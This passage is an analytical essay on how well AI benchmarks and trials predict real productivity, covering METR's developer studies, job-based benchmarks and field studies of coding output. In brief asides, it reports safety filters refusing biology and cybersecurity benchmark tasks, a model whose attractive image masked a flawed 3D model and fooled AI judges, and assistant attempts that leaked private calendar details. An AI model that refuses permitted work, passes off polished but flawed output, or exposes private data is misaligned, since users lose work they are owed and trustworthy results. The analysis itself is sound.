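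Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. This overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They were better at judging which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate. METR told 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts about the projects and the design of the trial, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted time savings of 39% and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

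METR considers this misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown. The slowdown's confidence interval almost reaches zero, but it is far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made. METR also expects the misjudgement to occur in more settings than the slowdown. It still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, partly because it didn't want to play down some tension between that result and its own work on time horizons.

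Nobody has established why the developers felt faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully address the question. They may have felt faster because AI made the work less tiring. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, and the screen recordings show that developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use it.

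The error makes surveys of productivity hard to interpret. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a median change of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work due to AI. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the true figure would be about 0.9x to 1.3x. But that correction is only a guess, since the survey asked about value and not time, the tools were a year newer, and people may have become better at judging them. The problem is more pressing for the largest claims, such as the roughly twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a METR investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

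### Why might AI have slowed them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. One of the five is developers' overoptimism about AI. Developers were free to stop using AI, so if they had known when it was wasting their time, they should have worked at least as fast as they did without it.

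Two other factors concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated themselves expert in than on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Much of what the developers knew about their projects had also never been written down. For example, one said that an odd-looking line of code had to stay because older data depended on it, but the model had no access to that information.

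The remaining two factors are the size of the projects and the unreliability of the models. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes AI proposed in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In the labelled recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

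Some of the obvious objections to the slowdown finding are weak. Developers who kept an editor similar to their usual one were still slowed down by 24%. The models were mostly the best available at the time, and the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out, because developers didn't visibly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, but several hundred hours might have helped.

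These explanations are tentative, because a trial with 16 people is too small to test many subgroups reliably. Still, they suggest that the same tools could have helped on a small new project or in an unfamiliar codebase.

### Does the slowdown contradict the benchmarks?

The researchers call the slowdown "some evidence" that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. The slowdown doesn't measure that gap, because it depended on the developers' choices as well as the models' ability. METR's own benchmark also gave little reason to expect the models to do well on these tasks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour and the tasks took an average of two hours even for people who knew the code well.

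A rough calculation shows how a model can solve a fair number of tasks and still cost people time. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. The developer spends c minutes prompting the AI, waiting and checking the result. With probability p the result is usable after r minutes of repairs, and otherwise she starts again by hand. Her expected time is

c + p × r + (1 − p) × T

which is less than T only if c < p × (T − r).

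METR's 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches for 18 of these tasks gives p = 38%, T = 78 minutes and r = 26 minutes. With these values, the AI would save time only if prompting, waiting and checking took less than 0.38 × (78 − 26), or about 20 minutes. At 80% success, the limit would be 42 minutes. The developers in the trial mostly worked alongside the AI instead of leaving it to work alone, so the formula only roughly describes what they did. But it suggests that a benchmark score can rise for some time while AI still slows people down, and that further gains can then make it save time fairly quickly.

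The trial also provides little evidence about other workplaces. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what repeated trials would find if their true effects varied as much as those in medical and economic trials do. The 95% range runs from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slows developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. METR's much narrower interval applies to developers and tasks like those in its trial. A forecaster who used 0.84x as the effect of early-2025 AI on programming in general would be claiming far more than the data support.

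### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026, it had data from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. That month, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

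| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's speedup is clearly distinguishable from chance. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that some people nevertheless presented the results online as an 18% productivity boost. The evidence for a change since the first trial is a little stronger. Judging from the intervals, the difference between +19% and −18% is slightly more than twice its standard error. But the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16, and they chose their tasks under different conditions.

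Part of the 2025 explanation for the slowdown was that the projects were large and mature. If that was a major reason, the new developers, who worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain is lower, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be chance.

### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

METR (2026) gives selection effects as the main reason to distrust these numbers. These are biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. By late 2025, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even when paid, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

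Suppose a developer has four tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. With AI, two still take four hours, one takes three and the last takes one.

| Tasks in the study | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | 12 | 25% |
| Without the task that AI speeds up most | 12 | 11 | 8% |

If she keeps the last task out of the study, even a perfectly run trial will find that AI saves her 8% of her time when it really saves 25%. Random assignment can't correct this because she has already removed the task. Adding more developers who behave as she does would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

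The same thing happens when the developers keenest on AI don't take part at all. Becker and colleagues had listed this as a possible bias in the first trial, but it became more serious as developers came to rely on agents. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to give up AI for half their tasks. METR thinks the increase in selection is due mostly to higher expectations of AI and partly to the lower pay.

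Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a bigger problem for the experiment than withholding tasks, which still leaves a fair comparison of the tasks that remain. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip may make the two groups of completed tasks different. If developers mostly gave up on the tasks that were slow by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

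METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. Based on this and interviews with participants, it concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

Calling the estimate a lower bound is a judgement that METR can't prove, and other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, she spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the work, and does something else during the 50 minutes that the agent runs. She appears to save 50 minutes if she reports only her own time, and nothing if she reports the whole hour. Several developers said they found it hard to decide what to report. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing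 and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI, in which case the times with and without AI don't measure the same work.

### How large could the hidden speedup be?

The selection argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gives reason to doubt this, because its developers were wrong even about whether AI helped them. If developers' expectations were unrelated to the real effects, withholding the tasks they thought most promising would not bias the estimate.

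The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's published data to look at how the effect of AI varied. Overall, AI saved 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save more than about an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of which tasks benefit, and this supports METR's argument. But TFD gives no measure of uncertainty, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference.

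TFD also estimated effects for individual developers, the largest of which was a 25% time saving. To allow roughly for missing data, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they resembled the observed tasks and developers with the largest benefits. This raised the estimated saving from 6% to about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. TFD presents this as a deliberately high scenario, not a best guess.

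Assuming that half the tasks are missing probably overstates the problem, because the 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. The resulting estimate is therefore not a good central one, but it isn't a ceiling either, because the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the data. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. If he had one such task and ten two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference, AI would cut his total from 40 hours to 22, an uplift of 1.8x. But his 20 hours is a guess about work he didn't do, and developers got guesses of this kind wrong in 2025.

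### A fixed task for everyone

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, kept developers from withholding tasks by giving them all the same one. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

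Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so the keenest AI users had less reason to avoid taking part. But this also means the 1.8x can't be compared with the 0.84x and 1.22x from the earlier trials, because it is the uplift from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. The total uplift from Fable 5 on this task would be 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure.

The task also suits AI better than most because it is easy to verify, since a participant only has to run the script and time it. METR's first trial took its tasks from projects whose developers had knowledge the models lacked, and whose reviewers cared about much more than the code's speed. The pilot is good evidence that a newer model can save skilled people a lot of time on at least one piece of research engineering, but it doesn't show how much of that time the first trial's developers would save on their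 own projects.

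## Does the gap shrink when benchmarks are built from real jobs?

The trials and pull-request studies all concern software, where researchers can time developers and run tests on their code, but forecasts of automation cover much more work. Since September 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from the work of lawyers, designers, bankers and other professionals. If benchmarks mislead mainly because their tasks are artificial, scores on these should be a better guide to useful work. But the best scores reported in 2026 range from 3% to 74%, so forecasters still have to check which parts of a job each benchmark includes.

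### How a job becomes a benchmark

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet. The model gets instructions and any files it needs, and returns a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts compare this with a professional's work, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

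The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had already paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The model gets the client's brief and the original files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, so the benchmark leans towards design, video, architecture and music. One project, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took the freelancer 60 hours.

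APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in those fields wrote the tasks and revised them to make them harder for models. In one task, the model has to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder it searches also contains another client's files and the privacy laws of countries outside the EU. A language model checks the answer against a rubric, a list of facts that a correct answer must contain.

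Epoch AI reviewed all three benchmarks in February 2026. The figures in the table come from that review, by Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files the model gets | Only what it needs | Only what it needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
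| Who grades | Human experts | Human experts | A language model |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work | Meets the rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have nearly the same standard for success, so the 70-point gap between their scores must come mostly from differences in the work and the tools. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people four times as long as GDPval's tasks and require images, video and 3D models, which AI handles worse than text. Some of the gap also came from the testers' choice of Linux machines, which don't run Photoshop, so the models had to use weaker programs.

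### Reading the scores

On GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's 60% of the time and rated the two equal another 14%, which gives the model its 74% score. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57% of their comparisons, so GPT-5.2 Pro did better than a typical professional by this measure. The score doesn't mean that the model could do 74% of anyone's job, or that the other 26% of its work was useless.

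The measure has its own weaknesses. *GDPval* (2025), the earlier preprint, notes that graders often consider style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says the human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to the business site Under30CEO. Random disagreement averages out over hundreds of tasks, but a shared preference for polished documents would not. Brand and Burnham say little is known about how OpenAI gets graders to think like a paying customer.

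Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that when OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the win rate of OpenAI's models had climbed from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals. Scores on the Remote Labor Index started at 2.5%, and about eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators could grade only 218 of the benchmark's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

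A sixfold rise in eight months suggests that AI can improve quickly on tasks that resemble real work. Better models probably account for most of the rise, but the testers also improved the tools. Early models had one hour per project and little useful software, while later ones ran in coding agents that could also operate graphical programs.

The Remote Labor Index team also tried replacing its human evaluators with AI. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model had flaws that a judge could notice only by opening the file. APEX-Agents also relies on an AI judge, but comparing a short answer with a list of facts is much easier.

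No newer GDPval score is comparable with the 74%, so a forecaster who plotted them all on one chart would get a meaningless trend. The research company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares models with each other and each model gets an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861, which ranks it against other models but doesn't measure how often it matches a professional. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports "GDPval" results that are rubric scores on 201 text-only tasks.

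### What a perfect score would leave undone

Brand and Burnham expect AI's real usefulness to rise with its scores on all three benchmarks, but they don't think even a perfect score would show that AI could do any of these jobs from start to finish. In each benchmark, someone has already decided what the task is and written it down. The model can't ask the client what she meant, show her a draft or learn that what it plans to propose is against company policy.

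Brand and Burnham predict that AI able to saturate these benchmarks would change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, delegating them and checking the results. They compare the three benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers only a small part of a job. The comparison seems apt, since programmers came to rely on coding agents even though maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed that benchmark.

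How much a model speeds up a job depends on how much time goes into work that GDPval omits. Suppose a professional spends seven hours on a GDPval task, after spending another seven working out what the client wants and gathering the files. Even a model that did the task instantly and perfectly would only double her speed. If the preparation took one hour, the same model would make her eight times as fast, though its GDPval score would be the same.

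### When the model has to find the facts

SemiAnalysis similarly complains that GDPval's prompts contain every detail the model needs, although gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. On 2 November 2026, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark that puts models in simulated workplaces and gives them up to eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts among roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would.

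Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that GDPx averages 11 fields with equal weight, and that some fields give partial credit while others only pass or fail an attempt. The 12% is therefore not quite the share of tasks Opus 5.5 completed, although news reports mostly took it that way. The zeros in law and finance aren't the main reason for the low average. Without those two fields, Opus 5.5 would average 12 × 11/9, or about 15%.

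Safety filters in Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also lowered some scores by interfering with biology and cybersecurity tasks. Astra ranks first if those two fields and the alignment tests are left out. The low scores fairly describe what a biologist would experience when the AI refuses to help, but they are a poor guide to what the model can do. A company that runs its own models without the filters could get much more out of them. I would also be a little wary of how SemiAnalysis got its tasks, because they came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and such firms benefit when models visibly lack something.

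GDPx differs from GDPval in more than the need to search for facts. It covers different fields and its tasks are probably harder, so the drop from 74% to 12% doesn't measure how much missing context lowers scores. APEX-Agents has cluttered folders too, and its best score in February was 30%, on tasks that take people only two hours.

The projects in Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark would take people several weeks, and the information they need is scattered over thousands of chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on just 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or returned unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A manager would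 have trouble catching such mistakes, because the finished work looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the same files.

### Hard even with the files supplied

Models can also do badly when no facts are hidden from them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns projects that took professionals days or weeks into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. The model gets a folder of input files and the relevant software. For most tasks, a program compares the model's result with the expert's.

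The best system, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks. It solved 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest, of which no system solved more than one. The same system scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. About a third of the tasks centre on graphical software such as design programs, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead of using it.

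These pass rates leave out a lot of partly finished work. On the easiest group, Codex earned 64.7% of the available credit but fully solved only 38.1% of the tasks. The usefulness of that partial work depends on how long a person would need to finish it, as with METR's unmergeable patches.

The benchmark probably also overstates AI's abilities because its designers reject any task whose result can't be checked against something definite. For example, they exclude "Design a role-playing game with monsters" but allow recreating an existing game. Models do unusually well on tasks that are easy to check, so they might do worse on a random sample of work from the same 55 fields.

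Yiyou Sun, one of its main designers, said the team wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. A best score of 24% in June 2026 is evidence against the 2026 date, but weaker evidence against 2027, given how fast scores on the Remote Labor Index rose. Sun and colleagues think that fields tend to progress faster once they have a widely used benchmark with checkable answers, so their exam may help agents improve until it is no longer a useful test.

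### Is it worth asking twice?

All these scores are averages over tasks, so they aren't enough for someone deciding which tasks to hand over to a model. A model that averages 60% might succeed 60% of the time on each task, or it might always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants, and had developers write 100 tasks that represent the common ones. The tasks are personal errands, such as answering a clinic or planning a trip, not professional work. A typical task comes with 188 files, which may include outdated notices and phishing emails. To pass, a model has to meet every criterion, including safety criteria such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply.

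Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions) at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task in each configuration. Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, Astra would pass at least one of three attempts on 95% of tasks (1 − 0.375³) and all three on 24% (0.625³). If the outcome depended only on the task, both figures would be 62.5%.

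| | At least one pass in three | Three passes in three |
|---|---|---|
| If attempts were independent | 95% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra's actual results | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| If the task alone decided | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Astra's failures cluster by task. It passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks and failed all three on 24.9%. Results were mixed on the other 26.3%. Since its average pass rate was 62.5%, Astra must have passed twice on 14.8% of tasks and once on 11.5%. METR found much the same pattern with GPT-5 on tasks of similar length.

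These shares can also be used to calculate how likely a second attempt is to go like the first. Two attempts at the same task both succeed in 48.8% + 14.8%/3 = 53.7% of cases. Dividing this by 62.5%, the success rate for single attempts, gives Astra an 86% chance of passing a task again after passing it once. The same reasoning gives it a 23% chance of passing after one failure and a 13% chance after two.

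Retrying is therefore a poor remedy for failure. Another attempt costs only about $1.10 in computing, but someone has to check it, and it will also be wrong more than three-quarters of the time. For work that comes up regularly, though, a trial run is quite informative. Suppose a task would take a person an hour and a failed attempt is worthless. By the break-even formula applied earlier to METR's patches, handing over an untried task saves time if instructions and checking together take less than about 37 minutes. That limit rises to about 52 minutes if Astra has passed the task once and falls to about 14 minutes if it has failed once.

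Varied work benefits much less from this. If success on one task doesn't predict success on the next, Astra would complete three different tasks without a failure 24% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the same task three times. For ten different tasks, it would do so about 1% of the time. Two jobs on which AI has the same average score can therefore differ a lot in how easily a company could automate them. The company could split up a repetitive job, giving AI the tasks it does reliably and keeping the rest for people, but a varied job needs a person involved throughout.

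*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows the same pattern beyond errands, in analysis with several stages. On one class of task, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks.

### How much of this is the grading?

ShellBench's rules are strict, and some failures would hardly bother a user. One task asks for a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at, along with the files that determined the choice. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the files. For a user who needed only the restaurant, the success rate would be 98% instead of 29%. On this task the benchmark understates how useful AI is, whereas the usual worry is that benchmarks overstate it. Without the rule about naming sources, Astra's overall score rises from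 62.5% to 70.5%.

The judge, a language model, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of individual criteria. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Such random errors make a model look less consistent than it is, so Astra's failures may cluster even more than they appear to.

Of Astra's attempts that met every correctness criterion, 6.5% broke a safety criterion. A user who checks only whether the answer is right would miss these serious failures. For example, an attempt with the right answer might also have sent a stranger something from her private calendar.

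### The same model at two companies

If some tasks are much harder for an AI system than others, its success at a company depends on how often each kind comes up. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this and shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

Two tasks are enough to see how this works. Suppose a benchmark consists half of drafting documents from supplied notes and half of finding facts in a messy archive. An older model succeeds at 70% of the drafting and 30% of the searching. A newer one succeeds at 90% of the drafting but is no better at searching. A law firm has four searching tasks for every drafting task, and a marketing agency has the reverse. (The numbers are invented.)

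| | Share of drafting | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Law firm | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Marketing agency | 80% | 62% | 78% |

With the newer model, the law firm gets 18 points less than the benchmark score and the agency 18 points more. In general, if drafting makes up a share w of the company's work and b of the benchmark,

success at the company − benchmark score = (w − b) × (success at drafting − success at searching)

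The difference disappears if the company's mix of tasks matches the benchmark's, or if the model is equally good at both tasks. It can go in either direction, so a forecaster can't assume that benchmark scores are always too high.

The table also shows a gap in trend. From one model to the next, the benchmark score rises by 10 points, the law firm's success by 4 and the agency's by 16. The benchmark includes every skill in this example. The law firm's progress is slow only because developers improved the task the firm seldom needs. If AI companies mostly improve tasks they can easily check, success in work that consists largely of other tasks will keep falling further behind the average score.

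Gans therefore recommends that organisations find out their own mix of tasks before they commit to a system, and that providers publish scores by type of task so that customers can reweight them. The mix also affects which improvements are worth paying for. A 10-point improvement in searching would add 5 points to the benchmark score but 8 to the law firm's success rate.

Companies can also choose which tasks to give to AI. The law firm could use the newer model only for drafting, where it would succeed 90% of the time but do less than a fifth of the firm's work. The firm would then report very good results in a survey about how well its AI performs, but disappointing ones in a survey about how much of its work is automated.

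Rankings on the newest benchmarks can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Opus 5.5 leads GDPx but comes sixth on ShellBench, where it scores 47.0% against Astra's 62.5%. Safety filters explain some of this reversal, since Astra also leads GDPx when the affected fields are excluded. Even so, Opus 5.5's rank on one benchmark could not have been predicted from its rank on the other.

### Which jobs do benchmarks cover?

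The mix of tasks in AI benchmarks differs greatly from the mix in the economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to the US government's database of 1,016 occupations. A language model did the matching, and people who checked a sample agreed with it about 90% of the time.

Most of the tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Other fields are also largely digital but have hardly any tasks:

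| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks are just as lopsided in the skills they test. Most focus on getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. They largely leave out dealing with other people, which matters in most jobs. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour whatever is easy to specify and verify.

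GDPval covers 47.8% of the job categories and 58.5% of the skills, more than any other benchmark in the study. But a category counts as covered if even one task falls into it, so a benchmark may have too few tasks to measure performance in the categories it covers. The study also predates Agents' Last Exam and GDPx, which were partly meant to fill such gaps in coverage.

Thin coverage makes the level gap uncertain in either direction. I expect models to do worse on most of the untested work, because AI companies have trained them hardest on programming, where results are also easiest to check. The results for law show how hard it is to be more exact. Every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks, but business and legal tasks were among the better fields on Agents' Last Exam for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which earned 50% to 55% of the available credit. The two benchmarks differ in how they give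 credit and in how much the model has to find for itself, and a forecast for lawyers would depend heavily on which benchmark is closer to lawyers' actual work.

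## Do the gains reach finished products, firms and revenue?

Someone who does part of a job faster doesn't necessarily finish more of it. This is easiest to check in software, because programmers' tools record almost every step. A developer saves changes in small batches called commits and groups one or more commits into a pull request. The project later publishes a release, a numbered version that people can install. Three recent studies measured how much of AI's effect on coding remains at the later steps.

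### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

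AI may not account for all of that rise. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred, cautious estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. A less cautious version of the analysis puts the gain at about 2x after nine months.

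The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and productive people accumulate more AI-written code because they write more code overall. Two alternative methods estimated gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as something that happened to everyone.

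People don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into more pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But none of this shows what the added code was worth. The company was close to an ideal customer for AI, so its result is better read as an upper bound than as typical. Even there, the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12%, possibly zero, in older ones. METR's 2025 study found a slowdown in large, mature projects, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

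### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect into later stages of development, using GitHub records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and an interactive agent edits files and runs code while the developer watches.

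| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With agents that work unattended included, the combined effect of all three kinds of tool is 180% for commits and 30% for releases.

The commit figures seem fairly reliable. Adopters and their matches followed the same trend before adoption, and the autocomplete estimate is close to what earlier field experiments found. To check whether people adopt new tools just when they are about to get busy, Demirer and colleagues also applied their method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with 23% more commits. Even if all of that 23% were bias, most of the effect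 of interactive agents would remain.

These percentages average each developer's own percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 300. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the total amount of code rose by much less than the average percentage.

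Counting releases also misses changes in how much each one contains. A project that publishes monthly will still make twelve releases a year if each one has twice as many features. The estimate covers only public projects and only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting a tool. It ranges from 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code to about zero for users of OpenAI's Codex, though that difference may come from who chooses each tool. Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them are paid consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but GitHub's interactive agent ranked last of the three on commits.

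### Completed tasks at hundreds of firms

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, analysed about 300 million recorded events from hundreds of software firms, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. After the firms introduced AI agents, the amount of code rose by about 30%, commits by a fifth and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks and larger features did not change significantly. Reviews of pull requests took 49% longer on average and drew 35% more comments.

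Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, says a preliminary version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It agrees that coding got faster while business results had not caught up, and says code quality didn't seem to suffer.

Centrum.cz reports "no significant change" without a margin of error, so the result might be compatible with a modest gain. The result could also depend on when firms choose to bring in agents and how much work teams count as one task. A team that started writing bigger tasks because AI made them manageable could produce more while completing the same number of tasks.

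Cycle times can fall even when reviews take longer, if coding time falls by more than review time rises. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports rising pull-request volume and falling cycle times at more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. But these figures are correlations published by a firm that sells this kind of measurement.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

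A large gain at one stage can easily become a small gain overall. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967 about computers, and people now call it Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose a piece of software takes ten hours to build, three of them spent coding. If AI makes coding three times faster, those three hours become one and the total falls to eight, so the whole job is 1.25 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other seven hours would remain, and the job would be 1.43 times faster.

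| Share of the work AI speeds up | 3x faster | 10x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25x | 1.37x | 1.43x |
| 60% | 1.67x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
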